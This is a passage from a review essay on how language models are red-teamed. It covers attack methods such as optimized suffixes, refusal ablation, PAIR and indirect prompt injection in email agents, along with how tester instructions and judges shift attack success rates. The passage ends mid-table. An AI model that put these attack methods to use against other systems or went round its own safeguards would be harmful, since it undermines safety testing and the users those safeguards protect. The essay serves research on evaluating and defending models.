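The four approaches overlap because some are defined by who does the work and others by the attack's method or target. For example, Andy Zou and co-authors wrote a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The review describes this work as a search but classifies it as a targeted attack.

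The line between dissentive and consentive risk is harder to defend. Feffer and colleagues treat the question "how to build a bomb?" as dissentive because some people may find an answer acceptable in some contexts. A footnote explains that researchers ask this question by default, even though related information is on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. Many developers have said their models should not answer it, so an answer shows that a safeguard failed, whether or not the answer itself worries anyone.

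That explanation is sensible, but it means that people disagree about particular answers, not about the topic of bombs. Nearly everyone would object to a model that gave strangers tested, working bomb-making instructions, but they would disagree about a vague paragraph that anyone could find in a library.

The consentive examples depend on context too. The review describes them as inadmissible in any situation, but companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training, and Majumdar and colleagues list phishing among the ordinary methods of security red teams. Security teachers write insecure code so that students can find the flaws. An assistant that manages someone's email should repeat a private phone number when that person asks. A model that recites a nursery rhyme word for word reproduces its training data without hurting anyone.

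Some of the individual classifications are also puzzling. One paper classified as consentive is about prompts that make image generators produce pictures that don't match the request, an error that everyone can see but that poses little danger. Another describes a way to correct wrong labels in datasets of harmful text, but people disagree about what counts as harmful, and so about which labels are wrong.

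The hard cases suggest that the spectrum between the two labels mostly measures how easily people can agree that a fault has occurred. Two people can check whether a model printed a real phone number, but they may never agree on whether a joke is hateful. The spectrum helps an organizer decide which harms need a written definition before testing starts, but not which harms are more serious.

### Whether researchers study the wrong harms

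Feffer and colleagues write that they don't consider any category of red teaming better than another. However, they later conclude from the totals that "undue effort" has gone into behavior that may be acceptable in some contexts, and that this takes attention away from harms that are never acceptable.

The totals are weak evidence for this, because a count of papers gives a handful of handwritten jailbreaks the same weight as Anthropic's crowdworker study, with its 38,961 attacks. That study is one of the 14 papers that deal with both kinds of risk. Including those 14, 83 papers study dissentive risk and 33 study consentive risk, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Among papers that study only one kind, the ratio is 3.6 to 1.

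Shared datasets distort the count as well. Among the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, the most reused dataset was AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests from the paper by Zou and co-authors. The requests cover topics such as weapons, hacking, malware, fake news and insults. A researcher who invents a jailbreak can test it on AdvBench without writing any requests, and the paper may then count as a study of dissentive risk even if nearly all the work went into the jailbreak. The paper by Zou and co-authors is also in the dissentive group, although malware seems as clearly harmful as phishing material.

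The review's other argument is stronger. Paul Röttger and co-authors found that safety measures had made some models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. This suggests that developers overcorrected, which is a good reason to define harms more carefully before training a model to avoid them. It doesn't show that testers spent too long on contested harms. Their paper is also one of the 69 dissentive papers, so the review counts a warning about excessive caution as part of the excessive attention to contested harms.

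One could also argue that contested harms need more research than agreed ones, because somebody has to work out their boundaries. Those boundaries may vary by country. One of the 104 papers, for instance, tests models against Chinese values, while other evaluations may reflect those of the English-speaking world.

### What the attacker can do

Researchers also assume very different attackers. In DeepMind's work on Gopher, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr assume an attacker who can tamper with the training process. Zou and co-authors assume one with enough computing power to search for an effective string of characters. Haoran Wang and Kai Shu assume one who can run a model both with and without its safety training.

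Each assumption about an attacker's access is realistic for some people. Someone with a free account can only type prompts, but someone who posts text online may influence a model if a developer later trains on that text. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. Feffer and colleagues suggest that future guidelines ask researchers to state and defend their assumptions.

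Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why these assumptions matter for attack success rates. They define a threat model for jailbreaking as three things, written M = (s, D, C):

- **s, the success criteria:** which responses count as undesirable.
- **D, the goals:** a probability distribution over the harmful requests that an attacker might make.
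- **C, the conditions:** the attacker's constraints, resources and information, including whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target itself or has to develop it on a different model.

An ASR then estimates the probability that an attack under conditions C succeeds, by the standard s, on a request drawn from D. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each exercise measures its own accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to a medical trial. Comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would be unfair, no matter how many patients took part.

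An experiment by Wan and colleagues shows how much the conditions can matter. They put the 520 AdvBench requests to two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using two attacks. One was the method by Zou and co-authors, which adds text to the request. The other removes the part of the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing, so the attacker has to have the model's parameters. The same judge, a language model with written criteria, scored all the answers:

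| Target | ASR with added text | ASR with an altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 91.3% |

Llama-2 and Llama-3 were almost level under the added text and about five points apart when the attacker altered the models. If one team had published only the 4.4% for Llama-2 and another only the 91.3% for Llama-3, a reader would conclude that Llama-3 was about twenty times easier to attack.

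Wan and colleagues tried eight judges, and altering the model worked better than adding text under every one, by 58 to 91 percentage points, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the gap between the attacks. Computing power was a factor, though, since they ran the added-text attack with less computation than its inventors did. An attacker with more computing power might well have got past 5%.

Both columns are useful, depending on how a model is released. A company that offers its model only through an API has little reason to fear the second attack, but a developer that publishes its model's parameters should assume that someone will try it. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their framework to prompting attacks and note that attacks that rely on a model's parameters need a different setup.

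### The 190 automated methods

For their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues classified 190 automated methods by different features. They recorded three things about each:

- **Harm guidance:** Guidance is explicit if the user can tell the method which harm to look for. It is implicit if the method learns what to look for from examples or from a classifier's feedback. Some methods use both.
- **Number of attacking agents:** A method has one attacking AI model or several, not counting the target and the judge.
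- **Fine-tuning:** Some methods involve further training of a model, and others rely on prompts alone.

PAIR, a widely used method, has explicit guidance, one attacker and no fine-tuning. The attacker, a language model, receives a description of the harm, writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's response. DeepMind's work on Gopher used implicit guidance, one attacker and fine-tuning. X-Teaming uses explicit guidance and no fine-tuning, and has one agent that writes attacks and another that improves the wording.

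The three features give twelve possible combinations, and the review found at least one method for each. PAIR's combination is by far the largest, with more than fifty methods, probably because a researcher needs only a well-written prompt and access to two or three models to build one. Only one method, RedDebate, combined explicit guidance, several attackers and fine-tuning.

These features are easier to check than whether a harm is contested, because readers can normally find them in a paper's methods section. But they don't cover which harm the researchers studied or what access the attacker had to the target.

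The review leaves out attacks that work only on a model's internals, so the 190 methods include neither attack from Wan and colleagues' experiment. The review is a good guide to what someone can do with prompts and further training, but it can't show how often researchers assume an attacker with full access.

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) traces how automated methods developed. The earliest exercises relied mostly on human-written prompts. Researchers later had language models write prompts in bulk, then built programs such as PAIR that refine a prompt over several attempts. More recent systems look for new strategies as well as new wordings.

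### Models and whole systems

Most of this research targets a model on its own. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 review deals mainly with model-level evaluation. Majumdar and colleagues consider this narrow focus a serious failing and propose red teaming at two levels. Their "micro-level" covers the model, and the "macro-level" covers seven stages in a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

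At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how people might misuse the finished product. During design, it would ask how users might game the system or rely on it too much. Majumdar and colleagues criticize many AI companies for testing only what they have already built, when it is too late to question the basic idea.

They don't count how many exercises test models and how many test systems, so their claim about current practice is a judgment, though it is consistent with the 2024 review's focus. Their proposal would also broaden the term "red teaming" further. Asking whether a product should exist is valuable, but many companies would call it a design review.

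Microsoft's published account of its work shows that at least one large company does test whole systems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. The targets included bare models as well as assistants, plugins and other applications. The team describes every operation with the same five-part scheme:

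- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person whom the testers imitate.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** what the testers do, from the broad stages of an attack down to the exact steps.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that follows, such as stolen data or illegal content.

For example, the system could be an assistant that summarizes a user's emails, and the actor a scammer who sends the user a message with hidden instructions. The weakness is that language models often can't tell instructions from the material they are supposed to read. The impact could be a summary containing a malicious link, which might lead to stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

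The actor in this scheme doesn't have to be hostile. Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. That makes sense for a company that wants to find faults before its customers do, but it departs from the NIST glossary's definition of a red team.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue for testing the whole system because an attack that works on a bare model may not work on the finished product, and testers who look only at the model will miss weaknesses in filters, databases and other ordinary software. In one operation, the team combined several weaknesses to extract private user data, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the full attack. Risk also depends on the product, since the same model's mistake could do much more harm in a summary of patient records than in a short story.

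Bullwinkel and colleagues also question whether many research papers imitate realistic attackers. Methods like the one by Zou and co-authors use calculations inside the model to build an attack. These methods take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. In Microsoft's experience, simpler techniques often work as well or better. The paper cites a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector, in which attackers used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The paper summarizes one company's experience and is not a controlled comparison, but it gives good reason to ask who would really carry out a given attack.

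The choice of target affects scores too. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot. If testers attack it with requests unrelated to banking, the resulting ASR may be misleading, and comparing it with another product's ASR could be even more misleading. They suggest reporting separate scores for prompts that fit the product's purpose and prompts that don't.

### The move to agents

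AI agents give testers even more to cover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that testers have to judge an agent's whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. It lists five ways to attack an agent: single prompts, conversations that gradually shift its goal, content that reaches it through its tools, changes to its stored memory, and messages from other agents.

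In a typical chatbot exercise, the attacker is the user, but in an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, and the user may be the victim. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* treats this as a central problem in red teaming agents. An exercise in which testers can only type into a chat window would miss such attacks.

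Researchers have quickly begun red-teaming AI agents. The 190 automated methods include attacks on agents that write code, repair programs, browse the web and run searches. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) cites at least four other surveys of agent security.

Human testing has been slower to expand to new kinds of system. According to the 2026 review, instructions for human testers typically cover non-agentic systems accessed through a chat window, while automated methods attack many kinds of system through APIs. Exceptions include the large public competition co-organized by the UK AI Security Institute.

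Benchmarks have gaps as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an account of another public competition, explains that earlier security benchmarks tested chat models with single prompts, and that benchmarks for tool-using agents came later. As of March 2026, none of the agent benchmarks covered both coding agents and computer-use agents, and none required the attack to stay hidden. Without that requirement, an attack that the user would notice and stop scores the same as one the user would never see.

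## How instructions change what an exercise finds

Testers mostly look for what the organizers ask them to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists testers' instructions among the factors that can significantly change an exercise's outcome, including which risks it covers. Feffer and colleagues argued in their 2024 review that red teaming is ill-structured. For the 2026 review, they ran an experiment on one loosely structured part, the instructions.

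They compare the influence of instructions to the framing effect, the finding in psychology that people often choose differently when the wording of a problem changes. They concede that some effect was almost certain, since language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. They wanted to know how large the effect is and which features of the instructions cause it.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

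Feffer and colleagues drew thirteen dimensions from the instructions in the 228 works they reviewed. Several of these, such as pay and timing, describe the exercise more than the instructions themselves.

| Group | Dimension | Range in published exercises |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Domain specificity | Any harmful behavior, or one named area such as medicine |
| | Length | One line to several hundred words |
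| | Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete sample attacks |
| | Definitions of harm | None, a short gloss, or several categories with criteria |
| Testers and target | Expertise | No requirement, or licensed professionals |
| | Target and access | A chatbot in a chat window, or agents attacked through an API |
| | Role | Only writing attacks, or also judging and reporting |
| | Timing | Everyone together in person, or each tester alone |
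| | Incentives | Pay, prizes, or appeals to help make AI safer |
| The rules | Conduct | Lists of forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethical limits |
| | Format | Free-form reports, or fixed templates |
| | Resource limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks for people, a set number of prompts for AI |
| | Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score during the attack |

Anthropic's crowdworker study is the usual example of an open-ended request, because Anthropic asked people "to make the AI behave badly". That phrase comes from a 169-word text. Anthropic also asked workers to be creative, discouraged them from simply fishing for swear words, and suggested four topics, including asking for help with a crime such as robbing a bank, but it did not define harm.

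The public competition that the UK AI Security Institute co-organized in 2025 was much more specific. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with an AI agent, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. In one of them, the agent is a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the contestant has to get it to reveal another patient's information. The goals fall into four categories: leaking confidential information, adopting aims that conflict with the agent's rules, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. (The contestants' instructions, as Feffer and colleagues quote them, mention five.)

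Anthropic's workers had to decide what counted as bad behavior, while contestants were given exact goals and could appeal to human experts if an AI judge rejected an attack. But the prizes rewarded success on those goals, so contestants had little reason to pursue other faults they noticed.

### Instructions for people and for AI testers

Instructions for human testers usually open with a goal, and many then suggest topics or tactics. Researchers at KAIST gave their testers cards with attack strategies, one of which used a devil persona. Organizers often set limits. Gray Swan told its cybersecurity professionals not to delete data or take services offline, but to note where they could have done so.

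Instructions for AI testers typically assign a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant", and then a goal. Many add that no ethical or legal limits apply, possibly because the attacking model's safety training would otherwise make it refuse. The instructions also tend to fix the output format, since another program has to read the output.

Instructions for models vary more in length than instructions for people. DeepMind's researchers could prompt a model with little more than "List of questions to ask someone: 1." and let it continue the list. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps revising its prompt, and the instructions it receives are more than 500 words long.

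Feffer and colleagues consider evaluation one of the sharpest differences between human and automated red-teaming. When people write the attacks, someone usually judges the results later. In many automated methods, a judge scores each attempt, and the attacker uses the score to write the next one.

The review also found that instructions for human testers more often name a field, such as healthcare, while those for AI testers ask for harm in general. It attributes this to AI testers lacking expertise that a specific instruction could draw on. That is doubtful for current models, which know a lot about medicine and law. A simpler explanation is that researchers who invent an attack method want it to work on any harm. The review also describes worked examples as present in many instructions for AI testers in one passage and as rare in another.

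### The experiment

Feffer and colleagues used AI models as testers, but they started from instructions for people. Instructions for AI testers depend so closely on the program around them that changing one feature at a time is difficult. The experiment had five steps:

1. **Choose templates.** The team took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute's competition. They ranged from 73 to 373 words.
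2. **Rewrite them.** A small open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each template for three risk domains (harm to autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail. This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 instruction sets.
3. **Write attacks.** The same model followed each instruction set and wrote 100 attack prompts. The prompts didn't work as they stood, so the team refined them with PAIR.
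4. **Attack.** The team used the attacks from each set on five open-weight targets: three Mistral models, the larger GLM-5.2, and GLM-4.7-Flash itself. That made 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave valid results.
5. **Judge.** Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rated every response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

The attacking model, the refinement method and the judge stayed the same throughout, so differences between instruction sets should come from the instructions.

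The levels of detail came from an existing list of AI harms. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only "physical harm", the middle version named loss of life, and the most detailed version added a specific request for a way to make the poison ricin. For psychological harm, the middle version named self-harm. For autonomy, the middle version named loss of intellectual property, and the most detailed version added a specific request for a long passage from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

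KAIST's original template asked testers to find harmful answers based on a South Korean stereotype. The most detailed physical-harm version kept the cheerful tone and bullet points but asked for answers about loss of life, and mentioned ricin. One resulting attack asked Mistral-Small to write a film scene in which an engineer builds an explosive, so the attacker did not always stick to the specific harm named in the template.

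### What changed the success rate

The overall ASR was 18.3% at the lowest level of detail, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% at the highest. The rise at the end comes only from psychological harm:

| Risk domain | Least detailed | Middle | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

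Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a closely guarded harm makes a target refuse. This fits GLM-5.2, where the attack success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% at the lowest level of detail to about 5% at the other two. But on Mistral-Small, it rose with detail, from 11.5% to 15.7%.

The other three features gave larger gaps:

| Feature of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
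| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Medium-length instructions do worse than both short and long ones. The team proposes that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones give it useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. It also suggests that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition sets a boundary that may trigger a refusal.

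They then fitted a statistical model that estimates the odds of success from four features: level of detail, length, examples and definitions. The model has a separate baseline for each risk domain, template and target, which keeps a weak target from making an instruction look effective. To test each feature, they removed it and measured how much worse the model fitted the data. All four features were statistically significant, though definitions only barely (p = 0.042). Length mattered most by a wide margin.

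The baselines also show how much the other choices matter. A typical change of risk domain multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for an ASR of 17%:

- Starting odds: 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205
- After a change of domain: 0.205 × 1.24 = 0.254, which is an ASR of about 20%
- After a change of target: 0.205 × 1.31 = 0.268, which is an ASR of about 21%

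Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of model to test, but both effects are modest here. The four features of the instructions explain about 6% of the variance in success, and adding the baselines for domain, template and target raises this to about 10%. Such figures are usually low for yes-or-no outcomes, but most of the variation still comes from something else, such as the wording of individual attacks.

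### Why the causes are uncertain

The team assigned the risk domain and the level of detail, so this part is a true experiment. It also least resembles a framing effect, because asking for ricin instead of "physical harm" changes the request as well as its wording. In the autonomy domain, the subject changes too, from controlling people's decisions in the least detailed version to copyright in the next. The drop in attack success rate from the lowest level of detail to the highest may therefore have little to do with detail.

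Length, examples and definitions are closer to framing, but they came with the templates and the team did not assign them, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Only Anthropic's and the competition's templates had examples, and only Meta's and the competition's had definitions. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing two templates with three others that also differ in many other ways.

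Some of those differences probably affected the results. Gray Swan wrote its instructions for professionals breaking into computer systems. The version rewritten for physical harm led the attacker to produce prompts such as one about checking whether a roof hatch opens without a key, which makes little sense as a request to a chatbot. This template is in the group without examples, so it may have lowered that group's attack success rate (ASR).

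Meta's template includes definitions, but it also has testers avoid clearly offensive wording and keep messages under about 30 words. Meta's first-draft attacks included "I'm so anxious." and "I've been polite and friendly." The wording and length rules could explain a low attack success rate as easily as the definitions could.

Length has the same problem, since in the team's illustration the short text comes from KAIST's template, the medium one from Gray Swan's and the long one from Anthropic's. The dip at medium length may partly reflect the roof-hatch problem.

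These attacks also make the ASR harder to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a framework in which an ASR depends on the set of harmful requests behind the attacks, and here each instruction set produced its own requests. Some were harmless, such as a request for a coffee shop logo. Answering a harmless request is not a guardrail failure, so an instruction set that produces many of them will have a low ASR no matter how weak the target's guardrails are.

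The results also probably look more statistically significant than they should. The statistical model has no separate baseline for each instruction set, so it treats the 100 attacks from one set largely as independent evidence. The 20,812 results came from only 45 instruction sets, which were adapted from five originals.

A single judge scored everything, and another judge might have given quite different success rates. The judge also counted very different answers as equal successes, including a description of how to extract ricin, presented as a scene in a novel, and a branding form for an energy drink that copied Red Bull's name and logo.

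### A stronger model

The five targets were open-weight models, most of them small. The team had asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models and received no reply. They also had authorized access to one proprietary frontier model, which they have not named, and repeated parts of the experiment with it.

The frontier model, added as a sixth target, resisted attacks much better than the other five. All four features (length, detail, examples and definitions) stayed significant in the combined data, but more than four-fifths of those data came from the original five targets. In the 4,153 results from the frontier model alone, length, previously the strongest predictor, was no longer significant (p = 0.33). Detail and examples were barely significant, and definitions had the clearest effect.

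Adding this model also undermines the comparison between risk domain and target. With six targets, a typical change of target multiplies the odds by about 5.7, compared with 1.31 for the first five. Starting from the same 17%, that would mean an ASR of about 54% with a weaker target or 3.5% with a stronger one. The choice of domain mattered about as much as the choice of target only because the first five targets were about equally easy to attack.

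The team also had the frontier model rewrite the templates and write the attacks. Success rates rose, and detail and length again had significant effects. The effects of examples and definitions were not significant (p = 0.083 and p = 0.18) until the team dropped the separate baseline for each template. They correctly argue that this baseline overlaps with the two features, since each template either has examples or doesn't. But without the baseline, the estimated effects of examples and definitions can include the effects of other differences between the five templates. The frontier results therefore support an effect of detail but are weak evidence about examples and definitions.

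### Evidence from human testers

All the testers in this experiment were AI models, and Feffer and colleagues present it as a reason to run studies with people. The closest evidence about people comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot.

A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template. The instructions specified which rule the tester should make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group. The tester then chose a topic.

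Weidinger and colleagues compared these conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowdworker study and the 2023 DEF CON competition. They used software to sort all of them, along with a set of flagged conversations from ordinary users, into twenty groups by similarity. Each exercise had a different center of gravity:

- **STAR:** gender and race bias, then medical topics, in line with its instructions
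- **Anthropic:** help with malicious acts, sexually explicit stories and crime
- **DEF CON:** questions about the model's training, personal and financial data, and passwords

They conclude that open-ended instructions do not lead to broader coverage than highly structured ones. The data support the narrower claim that detailed instructions can steer people toward chosen topics without making their attacks more repetitive.

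Contestants at DEF CON worked on set challenges, some of them about math, so the DEF CON data are a poor example of open-ended testing. The math challenges probably explain why 359 of the 437 conversations in the math group came from DEF CON. If so, the topics at DEF CON followed the instructions, as STAR's did.

Weidinger and colleagues point out that this comparison is not an experiment. The three exercises used different models and people. Pay also differed, with DeepMind paying by time so that nobody had a reason to rush and Anthropic paying by the set. A proper test would randomly assign people to different instructions for the same model.

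### The case for publishing instructions

Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions are part of the method and that organizers should publish them. If an exercise finds few harms of a certain kind, readers need the instructions to know whether anyone asked testers to look for them. They call an attack success rate "uninterpretable" without its instructions and say that exercises with different instructions are not comparable.

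The word "uninterpretable" is too strong for what they measured. The features they studied changed the ASR by about two to seven percentage points, so a reader could still tell a target that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 60%. Their argument about coverage is stronger and doesn't depend on the experiment. A competition with 44 set goals provides very little evidence about harms outside those goals, whatever its ASR.

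Feffer and colleagues propose that organizers who fear misuse describe their instructions along the thirteen dimensions instead of publishing them. An organizer could disclose, for example, that the testers were medical professionals who had two days, a written definition of harm and no sample attacks. This would take almost no effort and reveal little to an attacker.

They also recommend that teams with disappointing results try rewriting the instructions before paying for a stronger attacking model. That is sensible because rewriting costs almost nothing, but their results are a weak guide to what the new instructions should include. A team that used them to justify adding examples and deleting its definitions would be relying on differences between five templates, and its testers would have to decide for themselves what counts as harm.

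## What counts as a successful attack

Two teams can give their testers the same instructions, collect the same answers and still publish different attack success rates (ASRs), because their judges may count different answers as successes. Few researchers write their own definition of success.

Wan and colleagues found that 66 of the 76 papers they reviewed report an attack success rate (ASR). Researchers developed their own definition of harm in only 5 papers, adopted one from earlier work in 23, left the decision to an AI model acting as judge in 18, and gave no definition in 23. Some combined approaches, so the counts overlap. Fifty-three papers reuse an existing list of risks, 4 propose a new one and 19 have none.

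Borrowing a definition of success can make results easier to compare, as long as readers can tell which definition was used. When researchers don't state a definition, readers have to infer it from the judge, and judges differ a great deal.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, used in 14 of the 76 papers. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry", "never", "is not" and "Hello!", and an answer containing any of them counts as a refusal. Detailed instructions for a crime would therefore count as a refusal if they contained "never".

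Word lists also make the opposite mistake. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model answered with a warning to keep children away from detergent. Because the answer contained none of the listed phrases, the word list counted it as a successful attack.

Trained classifiers are the most common judges, used in 39 papers. They learn from labeled examples, so the categories in those examples limit what they can recognize. For example, OpenAI Moderation, a filter that OpenAI offers to software developers, has no category for misinformation.

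AI judges appear in 35 papers, and their instructions vary widely. One set requires only a harm rating from 1 to 5. Another has several rules, such as that vague answers don't count as successes and that a request for a program must be answered with actual code.

In 13 papers, people judged the answers, often alongside software. Their verdicts depend on what they know. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

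### Eight judges on the same answers

Wan and colleagues had eight judges score the same 2,080 answers to see how much the choice of judge matters. The answers came from the added-text and altered-model attacks on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The first author also labeled the 1,040 answers from the added-text attack without seeing the judges' verdicts.

The table shows the results for those 1,040 answers. The last four judges are the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions.

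| Judge | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Successes missed, out of 48 | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
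| Safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| Yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, or 89%. In 918 of those cases, they agreed that the attack had failed, and every one of those answers contained a refusal phrase. The judges split on the other 112 answers, which included 39 of the 48 that humans labeled as successes. At least one judge counted 122 answers as successes, but all eight agreed on only 10 of them.

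A judge can also produce the correct ASR while mislabeling individual attacks. The 1–5 scale missed 16 successes and counted 16 failures as successes, so its total matched the human total of 48. According to the human labels, a third of the successes it counted were failures.

That judge's ASR also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. The ASR is 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counts as a success, and 1.3% if only a 5 counts, as is the convention in some of the reviewed papers. Changing the cutoff on the 0–10 scale made little difference because most scores on that scale were close to 0 or 10.

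The choice of judge could also reverse which model appeared safer. The human labels and six of the judges put the two models within about one percentage point of each other. Llama-3 appeared more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation, while Llama-2 appeared somewhat more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

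Even that difference came mostly from the judge's errors. OpenAI Moderation counted 40 successes against Llama-3, but the word list classed 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without the request, and it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. A statistical test can't catch such errors because it only checks whether a difference is likely to be due to chance.

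The experiment was limited to two small models from 2023 and 2024 and to English requests from one dataset. One person wrote the criterion and applied it, and another labeler might have agreed with a different judge. The team also left the usual list of hazard categories out of its instructions to Llama Guard 3, which may have changed that judge's results.

Still, every judge ranked the two attacks in the same order, so the choice of judge matters most when two results are close. Results are often close when researchers compare similar models or test a new attack against the best existing one.

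Davis and colleagues found much larger differences by changing only the language model that served as judge. They asked each judge the same short question about whether the answer complied with the request. For one attack, an improved version of the added-text method, the ASR was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. The judges were small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They also gave feedback during the attacks, so the two figures come from separate runs with different answers. The 82-point gap therefore combines the judge's effect on the attack with its effect on the scoring.

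### Complying with a request and causing harm

Some of these disagreements are errors, but others come from judges that measure different things. One example is the joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, which a model wrote when a tester asked for fake news. A judge that looks for compliance could count this as a success because the model did roughly what the tester asked, while a judge that looks for possible harm could count it as a failure because nobody is likely to believe the headline.

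In a similar case from the experiment, Llama-3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation counted this as a success because they flagged the story for violence, which had little to do with fake news. The HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated the story as parody.

A model can also comply with a serious request without giving a harmful answer. For example, it may agree to explain how to make a bomb but give steps that would never work. Its guardrails have failed, but the answer is of little use to an attacker. In another case, the model agreed to a bomb request and then gave a recipe for sauce, and Wan and colleagues labeled that answer a failure.

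Their own criterion depends on how serious the request is. For weapons, hacking and serious violence, a model that agrees and provides steps has failed, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, defamation and insults, an attack succeeds only if the answer could plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. This is a sensible rule, but the resulting ASR depends on which harms the team considers serious. Another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere and report a different ASR for the same answers.

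According to *JailMeter* (2026), some jailbreak studies use toxicity scores to decide whether an attack succeeded. These scores measure toxic language, which a successful attack may not produce. When Wan and colleagues tried a toxicity classifier, it flagged 3 of the 1,040 answers, none of them among the 48 labeled successes. Most of the successful answers gave harmful instructions in ordinary language.

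### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say ASRs can be compared only if the probabilities are comparable and the measurements are accurate. Researchers can break the first condition by counting tries differently. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, Yangsibo Huang and co-authors reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack and 31% for the added-text method by Zou and co-authors, against the same model. They generated one answer per request for the added-text method, but for their own attack they generated 392 and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one.

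Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 392 tries is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98, or 98%

The 89% and the 31% therefore don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama-2-7B each request 50 times with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, partly because the dataset, which came from another team, included questions as mild as how to use adult dating apps. Still, any attack that gets many tries should have to do better than repeating the plain request.

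Researchers don't share a convention for counting attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three formulas in use: the average over all attempts, the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, and the share for which at least one of several attack variants works.

The condition about accuracy is harder to meet, because a judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected ASR as:

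expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their illustration, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. With 100 answers from each model, their figures work out like this:

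| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
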